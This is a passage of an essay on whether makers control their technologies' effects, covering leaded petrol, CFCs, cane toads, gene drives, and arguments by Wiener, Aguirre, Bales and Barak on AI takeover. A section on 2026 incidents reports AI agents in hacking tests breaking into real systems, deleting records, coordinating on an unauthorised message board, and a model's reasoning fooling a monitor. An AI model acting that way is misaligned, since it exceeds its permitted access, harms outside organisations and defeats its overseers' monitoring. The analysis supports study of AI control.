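Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, played a leading part in creating two products that did this kind of damage. In December 1921 he discovered that a little tetraethyl lead stopped engine knock, a form of uncontrolled burning that wastes power and can damage the engine. Alcohol also worked, but engines needed much more of it and General Motors could not patent it. Leaded petrol went on sale in Dayton, Ohio, in February 1923.

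In October 1922, before the additive first went on sale, William Mansfield Clark of the US Public Health Service warned his superiors that it could be a serious menace to public health. Midgley himself had to take time off in early 1923 to recover from lead poisoning. In October 1924 five workers died and dozens fell ill at a New Jersey refinery that was making the additive, and several cities and states stopped its sale. The physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted in 1925 that the wider poisoning would develop very gradually. By the time the public and the government noticed, he said, almost everyone would be using leaded petrol and many cars would run on nothing else.

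Croy cites lead in petrol as something nobody could have foreseen in 1908, which is reasonable because nobody was adding it yet. But by 1925 people knew enough to worry, and the product was still easy to stop. Its makers suspended sales for about a year while a committee of experts investigated. The committee compared small groups of men over a few months and reported in January 1926 that it saw no good grounds for a ban. It warned that harm might take longer to appear and asked for further studies, but the government left most of the research to the industry.

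The industry funded the work of Robert Kehoe, who became the leading authority on lead and defended a far too high safety threshold for adults of 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood. American health authorities now investigate a child's exposure at 3.5 micrograms. Genus and Stirling report that Collingridge wrote of a "Kehoe problem", in which a few experts dominate a field and their errors go unchallenged. Leaded petrol fits Collingridge's dilemma imperfectly because the people best placed to gather the missing knowledge had reasons not to.

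In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that Americans carried about 100 times as much lead in their bodies as people naturally would. The United States began to reduce lead in petrol in the 1970s, partly because lead ruined the catalytic converters that cleaned new cars' exhaust. The average blood lead level of young American children fell by more than 90% between the late 1970s and the 2010s. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996, and Algeria, the last country to sell it, stopped in July 2021.

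Estimates of the total harm from leaded petrol are very large but uncertain. Michael McFarland and colleagues calculated in 2022 that lead exposure, mostly from petrol, had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by about 824 million points in total, or 2.6 each on average. The United Nations Environment Programme estimates that ending leaded petrol prevents more than 1.2 million premature deaths each year. That figure extrapolates results from a few countries to the whole world, so it may be well off.

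### CFCs and the ozone layer

In 1928 Midgley and his colleagues found a new fluid for refrigerators. The fluids then in use, such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, were poisonous, and leaks sometimes killed people. The new fluid was a chlorofluorocarbon, or CFC, one of a group of chemicals that don't burn and are barely toxic. Midgley demonstrated this in 1930 by inhaling some and exhaling it over a candle, which went out. Manufacturers later used CFCs in spray cans, foam and cleaning fluids.

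CFCs barely react with anything near the ground, so they are safe in a kitchen but also last long enough to drift up to the ozone layer, which absorbs most of the Sun's harmful ultraviolet light. In 1974, thirty years after Midgley's death, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that sunlight would break CFCs apart there and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and in 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning dramatically every spring.

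In September 1987, 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which at first required them to halve their use of CFCs. The members later agreed to phase out CFCs completely, by 1996 in rich countries and by 2010 elsewhere, with a few exemptions. Every member of the United Nations has joined, and they have phased out about 99% of the ozone-destroying chemicals the treaty controls.

The ozone layer recovers slowly because some CFCs stay in the air for a century. The 2022 international scientific assessment forecast that, under current policies, ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic.

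| | Leaded petrol | CFCs |
|---|---|---|
| First sales | 1923 | Early 1930s |
| First warning of widespread harm | 1922 | 1974 |
| Worldwide end of most use or production | 2021 | 2010 |
| Years from warning to end | 99 | 36 |

This difference is surprising because rivalry between countries should have made CFCs a harder problem than leaded petrol. A country that removed lead from its petrol protected its own children whatever its neighbours did, but no country could protect the ozone layer alone.

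Substitutes explain part of the difference. The chemical company DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, opposed tight limits for years but accepted international limits in 1986, when it had reason to expect it could sell replacements. The firms that sold tetraethyl lead had nothing comparable to offer. Refiners could make good petrol without the additive, but they had to invest in new equipment, and the additive's makers would lose the business. One of those makers, Innospec, pleaded guilty in 2010 to bribing foreign officials to keep buying the additive. Many of the replacements for CFCs, however, trap heat in the atmosphere, and in 2016 governments amended the protocol to reduce the worst of them.

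The number of producers mattered too, but having few producers does not always make correction easier. A few dozen chemical plants made nearly all CFCs, so governments could count what left them. Even fewer companies made tetraethyl lead, and for decades this helped them take a common position and pay for most of the research. Their product was hard to remove because so many refineries, fuel stations and cars used it.

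Ozone loss was also easier to demonstrate than the harm from lead. Satellites produced pictures of the hole, and air samples showed how much of each CFC the world was releasing. In 2018 scientists used such samples to show that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012. Scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, and the emissions soon fell. Lead lowered the IQ of millions of children by a few points each, a loss no parent or doctor could see in any one child, so researchers had to compare large groups and rule out other causes such as poverty.

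The two products also differed in who was harmed and who would pay for the change. Rich countries made most of the CFCs, and ozone loss put their own people at risk of skin cancer. From 1990 those countries paid poorer ones to help them switch. Lead did the most harm to young children, often poor ones living near busy roads, while refiners and drivers would have had to pay for the change. Two cases are too few to show which of these differences mattered most. In both cases, however, people other than the maker corrected the problem. Outside scientists found or confirmed the harm, and governments acted on it.

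### Whether slow adoption leaves time to correct AI

Governments had decades to deal with CFCs after learning of the harm. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect that there will also be time to correct problems with AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they call AI a tool that people "can and should remain in control of" and predict that its largest economic and social effects will take decades. They distinguish between inventing an AI method, turning it into products, and getting people to adopt those products. A laboratory can improve its models in months, but a hospital still has to change its procedures, train its staff and decide who is liable for mistakes. Institutions can notice problems and respond during that time.

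As evidence, they noted that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. They argued that AI may even have spread more slowly than the personal computer when measured by hours of use.

In November 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan restated the argument with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026). They call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but still think that human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects. They now put more weight on reform, writing that existing institutions give stability but need serious changes, and that society needs to become much better at withstanding harm. They give the example of drug development, where AI may speed up discovery but clinical trials still take years. People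 who want the benefits, they argue, should ask how to make testing faster.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a reply to the 2025 essay, argues that the personal computer is a poor comparison for AI. It says AI is more like search engines, social media or smartphones, which spread within years, and that a survey of adults leaves out businesses that build AI directly into their software. It accepts that institutions adapt slowly but says this describes institutions rather than AI.

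Slow institutions also delay correction, and a delay that may be short enough for one technology may be much too long for another that spreads faster. Suppose a regulator needs four years to get from the first evidence of harm to a working rule. If use of the technology doubles every five years, it will grow by about 74% in that time. If use doubles every year, it will be 16 times as large.

Narayanan and Kapoor expected adoption to be especially slow where mistakes are dangerous. But *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) finds that AI is rapidly becoming integral to critical infrastructure in the United States, and that adoption is happening faster than the ability to guard against its risks is growing. This is evidence against relying on operators' caution, though it doesn't show how hard these systems will be to replace.

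The argument from slow adoption works best for harms that grow with ordinary use, such as job losses or poor medical advice. Slow adoption gives much less protection against harms that a few people can cause on purpose. One group could use a model to attack a power grid even if most offices use AI for only a small part of the day. Slow adoption can also delay the discovery of rare or gradual harms, because fewer people are using the technology.

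How easily a company can correct its models depends partly on how it distributes them. If customers use a model on the company's computers, the company can repair or withdraw it for everyone at once. If the company has published the model's weights, a correction reaches only the users who choose to install it. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, which is one reason they want defences that don't depend on controlling the models.

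The European Union is now testing whether a public institution can correct AI in time. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model, and order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

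The Commission therefore has much of the authority that the argument from slow adoption requires, but it may not act quickly enough. It took almost seven years, from November 2010 to June 2017, to decide its first major competition case against Google, and AI companies replace their leading models several times in that time. The power to recall a model is also much weaker once its weights are public.

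## Technologies that act or reproduce by themselves

The effects of most technologies depend on people's decisions at every step, so a law or a price that changes those decisions also changes the effects. Bans on leaded petrol worked because someone had to make, sell and burn every litre. An AI model's published weights likewise do nothing until someone runs them. But toads released into the wild breed without any human decision, and some machines now carry out thousands of steps after a single instruction.

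The outcome of releasing anything that breeds depends mostly on how many descendants each individual adds to the next generation on average. If the number is 0.5, a release of 1,000 leads to 500 in the next generation, then 250, and the line dies out after about 2,000 individuals in all. If the number is 1.5, the twentieth generation after the release has more than 3 million members. If the maker regrets the release, stopping production is enough in the first case but not in the second.

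From the 1950s, the United States fought the screwworm, a fly whose maggots eat livestock alive, by releasing huge numbers of flies sterilised with radiation, so that wild flies that mated with them would produce no offspring. The government could stop the releases at any time, and because the sterile flies could not reproduce, none would remain a few weeks later.

### Toads, viruses and moths

In June 1935 Reginald Mungomery, an entomologist working for the Queensland sugar industry, brought roughly 100 cane toads from Hawaii to eat the beetles whose grubs were destroying sugar cane. The toads bred in captivity, and in August his team released about 2,400 of their young. Walter Froggatt, a retired government entomologist, warned that they could become a great pest. The federal government banned further releases but lifted the ban in 1936.

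The toads had almost no effect on the beetles, because the grubs live underground and the adults feed high on the cane. They ate other animals instead, and their poison killed many of the native predators that tried to eat them, such as quolls and large lizards. By 2009 the toads had reached Western Australia, roughly 1,800 kilometres from where they were released. Common estimates put their number above 200 million.

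The toads also got faster. Ben Phillips and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2006 that the invasion was advancing about five times as quickly as in its early decades, and that the first toads to reach a new area had longer legs than later arrivals. The quickest toads gather at the front, where they can breed only with one another, so their young tend to be quick too. Mungomery had not chosen this extra speed and could not have found it in the toads he released.

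Something similar happened in a more careful programme, when Australian government scientists released the myxoma virus in 1950 to kill the descendants of Thomas Austin's rabbits. The rabbits numbered perhaps 600 million by then. The first trials seemed to have failed until mosquitoes spread the virus along the rivers that December. It killed more than 99% of the rabbits it infected, and within about two years the population had fallen to perhaps 100 million.

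Then both the virus and the rabbits evolved. A rabbit that died within days gave mosquitoes little time to pick up the virus, so milder strains spread better and soon replaced the original. Surviving rabbits passed on their resistance. When the virologist Frank Fenner and his colleagues exposed young wild rabbits from one district to the same strain each year, the death rate fell from about 90% to about 25% in seven years. Rabbits never returned to their old numbers, so the scientists got much of what they wanted, but they could not keep the virus as deadly as the strain they had chosen. Their successors later tested a second virus on an island off South Australia, and in 1995 it reached the mainland before the government had approved its release.

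Others could also get the myxoma virus. In 1952 Paul-Félix Armand-Delille, a retired French doctor, infected two rabbits on his walled estate west of Paris. The disease escaped the estate, reached Britain in 1953 and killed most of the wild rabbits in France within a few years. A French court fined him, and foresters later gave him a medal.

Releases of this kind sometimes work as intended. From 1926 Australia used a South American moth, *Cactoblastis*, to destroy prickly pear cactus that had overrun an area about the size of the United Kingdom, and within about seven years farmers had most of the land back. But people also took the moth to the Caribbean in 1957, and by 1989 it was in Florida, where it attacks native cacti. Scientists can't correct a mistake after releasing an insect, so they now test what each species will eat beforehand. This is partly why many later programmes have used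 insects without serious known harm.

### Gene drives and their limits

Genetic engineers can now design genes that tend to spread through a population. An animal normally passes each of its two copies of a gene to about half its offspring, so a new gene that neither helps nor harms its carriers stays about as rare as it started. A gene drive is a piece of DNA that includes instructions for cutting the same spot on the partner chromosome. When the cell repairs the cut, it copies the drive onto that chromosome, so an animal that inherited one copy passes the drive to nearly all its offspring rather than about half.

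Suppose that the copying always works, carriers are as healthy as other animals, and mating is random. The only animals that pass on a drive-free copy are those that inherited one from both parents. If p is the share of gene copies without the drive, these animals make up p × p of the next generation, so the drive-free share is squared each time:

share without the drive after n generations = p^(2^n)

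If a release brings a gene drive to 1% of gene copies, the drive reaches 47% after six generations, 92% after eight and more than 99.9% after ten, while an ordinary gene would still be at about 1%. Some mosquitoes go through ten or more generations a year.

This makes gene drives attractive against malaria, which kills about 600,000 people a year. In 2018 researchers at Imperial College London reported a drive that makes female malaria mosquitoes with two copies sterile, and it wiped out caged populations within 7 to 11 generations. A drive would spread less predictably in the wild, because mosquitoes are spread unevenly and some may carry mutations that stop the drive from cutting. Nobody is known to have released an engineered gene drive in the wild. Because mosquitoes cross borders, a single country that released one could in effect decide for all its neighbours.

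Researchers have therefore designed drives that should stop by themselves:

- In a daisy-chain drive, element C makes B spread and B makes A spread, but nothing makes C spread. If C has a cost to its carriers, it dies out over the generations, then B loses its advantage, and finally A does.
- A threshold drive spreads only where it is already common. In the simplest version, the offspring of a carrier and a non-carrier die, so whichever type is rarer wastes more of its matings and disappears. If the two types are otherwise equal, the threshold is one half, and a few strays that reach the next valley will not take it over.
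- A reversal drive would spread through the population after the first drive and overwrite it. It adds another self-spreading organism to the wild and may not restore the original gene exactly.

Daisy-chain and threshold drives require much larger releases and would be poorly suited to eliminating a mosquito species from a whole continent. Keeping a technology correctable usually involves this kind of trade-off. The limits on the drives' spread can also fail, for instance if a rare rearrangement of DNA lets one element of a daisy chain start copying itself. Designers have to build these limits in before the release because they can't reach the animals afterwards.

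### Wiener on machines that are too fast to stop

A machine can escape correction without reproducing. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, attacked the belief that, because a machine produces only what its makers put into it, they can always intervene in its operation. His main reason was that even a machine no cleverer than its makers may finish its task long before they understand how it is doing it. Their criticism is then correct but too late, like the reaction of a driver who sees the wall only when the car is about to hit it.

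Wiener also distinguished being able to stop a machine from knowing when to stop it. He compared operators who have an off switch but do not know when to use it to patients with ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because they can no longer sense the position of their limbs. In his example, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum output and goes bankrupt from unsaleable stock before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

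The trading firm Knight Capital lost control of its own trading system on 1 August 2012. A faulty software update made the system send more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. Its engineers were watching and had full access to the machines, but they misread the problem and made it worse by removing the new code from the servers where it was working properly.

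People can still control the effects of a machine that acts too fast for them to intervene. An airbag inflates in a few hundredths of a second without any input from the driver, but its designers knew exactly what they wanted it to do and tested it in the conditions it would meet. Wiener wrote that if people cannot interfere once a machine has started, they need to be sure that they have given it the purpose they "really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". He feared that this would be hardest in war. Nobody could train a machine on enough real nuclear wars, so it would have to learn from war games, and if the scoring was wrong, it might choose a strategy that won on points but destroyed the nation.

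He also saw a deeper conflict in slaveholders' wish for slaves who were both obedient and intelligent enough to be useful. He thought that complete intelligence and complete subservience could not go together, and he imagined that many clever Greek slaves had in practice run the affairs of their duller Roman masters.

### Aguirre's argument that AI would absorb power

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of AI, argues in *Control Inversion* (2025) that the more intelligent, general and autonomous AI becomes, the more it will take power away from people instead of giving it to them as a tool does. On his account, the first company or country to build superintelligence would therefore not possess it for long, if at all.

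According to Aguirre, meaningful human control would require people to understand what the system was doing and to be able to change its goals, limit its behaviour, overrule its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He gives three separate reasons why people would fail to keep this control.

Controlling an AI agent whose goals conflicted with people's would be adversarial, because people would be struggling against something faster and better at strategy than they are. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) contrasts this with an ordinary accident. A melted nuclear reactor can do terrible damage, but it doesn't try to spread or avoid being cleaned up, as such an agent might. Even the toads, which could spread, had no plan to defeat the people trapping them.

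Aguirre's next reason applies even to an AI that means well. He explains it with the example of a chief executive who operates at one fiftieth of the speed of everyone else in the company. While the executive sleeps for eight hours, more than two weeks pass for the staff. An executive who could make 50 decisions a day at normal speed makes only one per company day. As Clark (2025) retells the story in *Import AI 435*, the staff develop well-meaning ways of working around their boss so that they can do their jobs. The executive ends up deciding very little, even though nobody rebels.

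The last reason is that AI companies are under pressure to remove human checks, because they are racing one another and their customers save money by delegating more to AI.

On the Clearer Thinking podcast (*AI*, 2025), Aguirre distinguishes safety from control. Parents try hard to keep their children safe, but the children do not control them. Employees may disagree with a chief executive about almost everything and still follow orders. He doubts that people could control a superintelligence any more than a fern could control General Motors, so he thinks human survival would depend on the superintelligence caring about people. He calls autonomy and control almost antithetical, because control requires human input and an autonomous system acts without it. A system that must wait for human approval can only run at human speed.

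The comparison with the chief executive is persuasive about step-by-step approval but less so about control over outcomes. A company's board that meets only six times a year can still decide the company's direction, because it appoints the executives, sets their budgets and hires auditors. Parliaments control armies in much the same way. These methods work partly because auditors think about as fast as the people they audit. If AI ran at 50 times human speed, the auditors would have to be AI systems too, and people would need a reason to trust them.

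Autonomy also comes in degrees. An agent that may work for an hour, on a copy of the data, with no way to spend money, is autonomous within limits that someone else has set. On Clearer Thinking, Aguirre recommends similarly limited systems, which lack at least one of high intelligence, generality and autonomy. One example is AlphaFold, which only predicts the shapes of proteins. He accepts that controlled superintelligence might be possible in theory if developers expanded its abilities gradually and proved mathematically that it would behave as intended. His claim that nobody will achieve this is therefore largely a prediction about what companies will do.

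Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, finds the arguments increasingly hard to rebut, because faults that Aguirre and others warned about for years now appear in AI systems that people use. These confirmed predictions are a good reason to take the warnings seriously, but they concern particular faults. Predicting a permanent loss of human power is a much larger claim and needs further premises.

### What has to be true for people to lose power

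In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales (2024), a philosopher at Oxford, shows that AI systems could gain a great deal of power without people necessarily losing any, because "power" has two meanings. "Power to" is the ability to get things done, and one person can gain it without anyone else losing it. For example, a researcher who gets rich by curing cancer can do more, and so can the patients. "Power over" is the ability to make others do what they otherwise would not, and if it is illegitimate, the people subject to it do lose power. The usual argument that AI systems will seek power is that money and resources help with almost any goal. This argument concerns "power to", so it doesn't directly show that AI systems will seek power over people.

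Bales distinguishes three ways in which people could lose power. AI systems could dominate them, meaning hold illegitimate power over them. People could also lose the capacity to build good lives for themselves, or humanity could lose its say in where civilisation is heading. One of these can happen without another. For example, if AI systems settled the rest of the galaxy and left Earth to its inhabitants, people could still live well but would have no influence over most of civilisation.

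To get from powerful AI to any of these outcomes, someone has to defend further claims, of which Bales lists ten:

1. Some AI systems will pursue goals.
2. Some of these goals will be broad, covering long periods and large scales, with more always being better.
3. People will not control the goals well enough to make them compatible with human flourishing.
4. The goals will give the systems reason to seek power.
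5. Some of the systems will be much more capable than people at the relevant tasks.
6. They will outnumber people.
7. People will voluntarily hand them substantial power.
8. At some stage, AI systems will be strong enough to overpower people but still have something to gain from human labour or something to fear from human resistance.
9. Force will serve the systems better than trade and cooperation.
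10. They will seek power in situations where their gain is someone else's loss.

Bales says that people could lose power even if some of the ten claims were false, and might keep it even if all were true, so multiplying the claims' probabilities would be a mistake. For example, an AI that took nearly all the world's resources could ruin people's lives without wanting anything from them or fearing them, so this could happen even if the eighth claim were false. It also would not require force against anyone in particular.

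How much reason an AI system has to seek resources and power depends heavily on how broad its goals are. A system asked to advise on one share purchase within the next minute needs few resources, and who governs the country makes little difference to its task. If it were told to make as much money as possible, for ever, it could always use more resources and might treat even slight human interference as an obstacle. Bales considers it an open question whether AI systems will have goals of this sort. He also thinks that force could be a poor strategy for them, because people would fight back with the help of whatever AI they still controlled, and trade often takes fewer resources than war.

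He concludes that the case for radical disempowerment is fairly strong if we accept the most extreme assumptions about AI, but that the arguments for those assumptions remain speculative. Since 2024, some of the milder claims have become much easier to defend. Companies now sell agents that pursue goals over many steps, and customers give these agents access to code, email and money. This supports the claims about goals and delegation, but not the claim about unlimited ambition.

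### Barak's reply that people can choose

The computer scientist Boaz Barak, who works on AI safety at OpenAI, accepts that AI will become far more intelligent than people but denies that this determines who will be in charge. In *All Watched Over*, Barak (2026) recalls that computers in the 1960s were huge machines that many on the left associated with the military. A group of Californian hobbyists wanted small, cheap ones that ordinary people could use, and their movement led to the personal computer. AI is now moving the other way, into ever larger data centres, because more computing power makes it more capable. Barak worries that a concentration of power, in a few organisations or in AI itself, could be the "default path". But he thinks people, institutions and legislators can still decide how much efficiency to give up for safety and individual freedom.

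He answers two arguments for handing over control. The first is that markets will force people to do it. He replies that an economy depends on what people value, which AI will change in ways nobody can foresee. The second is that safety requires putting one trustworthy company, government or AI in charge. He replies that governments have often used real threats, such as Soviet spies in the McCarthy era, to justify taking away people's freedoms. He wants no party to have a monopoly on intelligence, and compares this to the checks and balances that have let the United States survive presidents who were neither saints nor geniuses.

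People can keep some authority over an agent without approving everything it does. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions an hour and a person can review one a minute. The person can check 6% of the actions. If 3% are hard to undo, such as deleting records, sending money or publishing software, one reviewer can check all of those in half an hour. Hospitals and banks already do this when they require a second signature only for dangerous drugs or large transfers. The method works only if people know in advance which actions are dangerous and the agent can't get around the checkpoint.

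Barak's reply shows that a choice exists, but not who will make it. Businesses that would all rather keep human reviewers may still drop them, as in the prisoner's dilemma. His position is strongest as advice about timing. He says the distribution of power has to be built into the technology during development and deployment, because people may never get power back from a centralised system. Designers of gene drives apply the same reasoning to limits. But spreading AI widely also has a drawback, since nobody can recall a system that everyone has.

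### AI agents that left their tests in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. At first the attack looked like the work of one or two agents. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated without payment from OpenAI and focused on 7 to 13 July, according to its account of the incident (2026). The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports METR's main findings that about 700 agents took part in the attack over six days and about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. The agents were trying to find out how to get past a standard hacking test.

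In an assessment published in September, Anthropic described four similar cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target and deleted records. An internal research model stopped its attack once it recognised that the systems were real. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a further case, reported by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after testers had deliberately given it internet access.

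These cases support only limited conclusions, because the companies had switched off safeguards that protect their public products and had told the models to hack something. Anthropic found no sign that its models had coordinated with one another, hidden evidence or pursued any goal beyond the exercise. It thinks the same behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. In Bales's terms, these agents had narrow goals, which did not include power for its own sake.

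Even so, the models did things their makers had not chosen and would have forbidden, and the makers found out late. One of Anthropic's four incidents happened in January, but its staff found it only in August, after an earlier search had missed it. This is another example of Wiener's ataxia, because the company could have stopped any of these runs at any moment if it had known what was happening. Its tests before release had not revealed misbehaviour this serious. One of its newer monitoring systems, an AI that reads a model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify everything as a simulation. Using fast machines to supervise other fast machines, which a reply to Aguirre would require, is therefore still unreliable.

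Incidents like these were rare. Anthropic's first search covered roughly 141,000 records of tests in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. In six of those tests, or about one in 23,500, the model attacked real systems. But companies now run agents in enormous numbers, and at the same rate, a million such tests would produce about 43 incidents. The rate is only a rough guide, because it depends on how many of those models actually found an open connection.

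The makers also had some success in correcting this behaviour. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 situation as a simulation, that model took seriously harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for two newer models. A maker that can more than halve the rate of a fault between models has real influence over it, but a 30% rate is far from reliable control. Anthropic could not find a single cause for the behaviour.

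In August 2026, Anthropic published a *Risk Report* on its own models. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on it, notes that the company had raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment, meaning model behaviour that conflicts with what the makers intend, from "very low" to "low". The company also disclosed that it had failed for eleven months to notice a gap in the filter meant to stop its models from helping with chemical and biological weapons.

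In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the power to block publication or remove passages but did neither.

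Safety that comes from a machine's limited abilities disappears as the machine improves. It is different from the control gained by training a machine to act safely. The 2026 incidents and reviews don't settle whether training and safeguards will improve quickly enough to replace those limits. They don't confirm Aguirre's view that this is practically impossible, since nobody has yet tested it on a system much more capable than people. But they are a reason not to assume that training and safeguards will improve quickly enough without special effort.

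There may not be much time to find out whether the developers of AI can control its effects. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined the danger from AI that speeds up AI research. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

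## The comparison with telescopes, microscopes and other instruments

The telescope is a natural comparison to raise against the idea that building a powerful technology brings control over its effects. A telescope cannot reproduce or act on its own, but it can still have effects that its maker never chose. A powerful one lets its owner see far, but gives the owner no power over the planets or over what people do after learning about them. How much this proves about other technologies depends on how much an argument from analogy can prove.

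### How to test an analogy

In 1785 the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might be inhabited because, like Earth, they orbit the Sun, get light from it and turn on an axis, and several have moons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) sets out his argument in a table devised by the philosopher Mary Hesse, with the familiar case in one column and the new case in the other. The features the two cases share make up the positive analogy, and their differences make up the negative analogy. The neutral analogy consists of features of the familiar case that nobody has yet checked in the new one. Someone arguing from analogy predicts that the new case shares one of these unchecked features, as Reid did with life.

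Counting similarities is a poor way to test an argument from analogy. Venus shares most of the features on Reid's list, but its surface is hot enough to melt lead. Hesse instead required that the shared features be causally connected with the predicted one in the familiar case, and that no known difference between the two cases remove an essential part of that connection.

Her causal requirement is slightly too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with laboratory electricity, including colour, a crooked path and the ability to melt metals. Sharp points attracted laboratory electricity, so he predicted that they would attract lightning. He didn't treat the list as proof, and ended it with "Let the experiment be made." His prediction was right, although he could not explain why the properties went together.

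Paul Bartha, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, proposed a looser version in his book *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010). It requires anyone who argues from analogy to first state what connects the shared features with the conclusion in the familiar case. The connection may be a mathematical proof or a reliable correlation as well as a cause. There must then be no good reason to think that the new case lacks anything the connection depends on. Other similarities and differences don't matter. For example, the telescope comparison can hold even though a telescope contains glass and an AI model does not.

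One counterexample refutes the claim that creating a powerful technology always implies control over its effects, but it is a weak basis for predicting what will happen with a new technology. Suppose someone has no idea what share of powerful technologies escape their makers' control, and treats every share from 0 to 100% as equally likely. For this person, the chance that the next technology will escape is 1/2. Learning that one technology, picked at random, escaped should raise that chance to 2/3. The telescope should raise it by less, because people choose it as an example for how well it illustrates the point.

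### The comparison set out

The comparison between telescopes and AI models looks like this in a version of Hesse's table.

| | Telescope | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | Reveals things that nobody knew | Reveals things that nobody knew |
| Shared | The maker does not decide what is there to find | The maker does not decide what is there to find |
| Shared | Others can build one and check the findings | Others can build one and check many of the findings |
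| Different | Does nothing with what it reveals | Can act on what it reveals |
| Different | Shows whatever is in front of it | Its maker can train it to refuse some requests |
| Not yet known of AI | The maker could not decide what followed | ? |

The second and third rows contain the connection that Bartha asks for. A maker can decide how well an instrument works, but not what it will reveal or what other people will do once they can see it too. Here "powerful" means able to do a lot for its user, which avoids the ambiguity that makes the opposite argument look stronger than it is.

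Writers also use these instruments to make other points about AI. Howarth's *Artificial Intelligence and the New Scope Temptation* compares AI with the telescope and the microscope to warn that seeing more is not the same as knowing better. This warning has little to do with control.

Controlling an instrument can mean deciding who has one, what people use it for, or what happens as a result of their findings. Someone can have one of these kinds of control without the others.

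### Lipperhey, Galileo and the Church

On 2 October 1608 the governing assembly of the Dutch Republic considered a request from Hans Lipperhey, a spectacle maker in Middelburg, for a thirty-year patent or a pension. He had put two lenses in a tube to make distant things look near. The assembly had the device tested from a tower in The Hague, saw its value in war, and ordered versions for both eyes. Within weeks Jacob Metius of Alkmaar asked for a patent on the same device. In December the assembly refused Lipperhey a patent because several other people already knew of the invention, but it paid him 900 guilders for three instruments.

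Several people may have invented the telescope independently, but copying did more to spread it. Spectacle makers across Europe already stocked lenses, so a rumour of how the device worked was almost enough for them to build one. By the spring of 1609 shops in Paris were selling small telescopes. That summer Thomas Harriot drew the Moon through one in England, and in August Galileo showed the rulers of Venice one that magnified about eight times. Lipperhey had tried to keep control of the telescope but lost it within a year, so he never had a chance to decide how people would use it.

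Galileo kept an advantage for longer because his telescopes were better than anyone else's. By early 1610 he had one that magnified about twenty times, and with it he discovered four moons of Jupiter. He deliberately sent telescopes to princes and cardinals and not to rival astronomers. Johannes Kepler, the emperor's mathematician in Prague, asked for one without success and had to borrow one that Galileo had sent to the Elector of Cologne. Kepler saw the moons that autumn, and the Jesuit astronomers in Rome soon confirmed them too.

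Galileo wanted the Church to accept that the Earth goes round the Sun. Instead, it condemned the idea in 1616, and in 1633 the Inquisition made him renounce it and confined him for the rest of his life. His findings had not settled the question. Through his telescope he saw that Venus has phases like the Moon's, which ruled out Ptolemy's ancient system. But the phases also fitted a scheme by the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe, in which the planets circle the Sun and the Sun circles the Earth, and many Jesuits adopted that scheme.

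Galileo did not invent the telescope, but he made the first ones good enough for these discoveries, used them himself and worked for years towards a particular result. This makes him a better counterexample to the universal claim than Lipperhey, who mainly wanted the profits.

The Church did not control what followed either. It could silence Galileo and frighten others, including René Descartes, who held back a book when he heard about the trial. But a Latin translation of Galileo's banned *Dialogue* appeared in Strasbourg in 1635, and anyone with a good telescope could look at Jupiter. The Church influenced how quickly Catholic countries accepted that the Earth orbits the Sun, but it could not decide whether they would. It removed the *Dialogue* from its list of banned books in 1835.

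### Leeuwenhoek's secret

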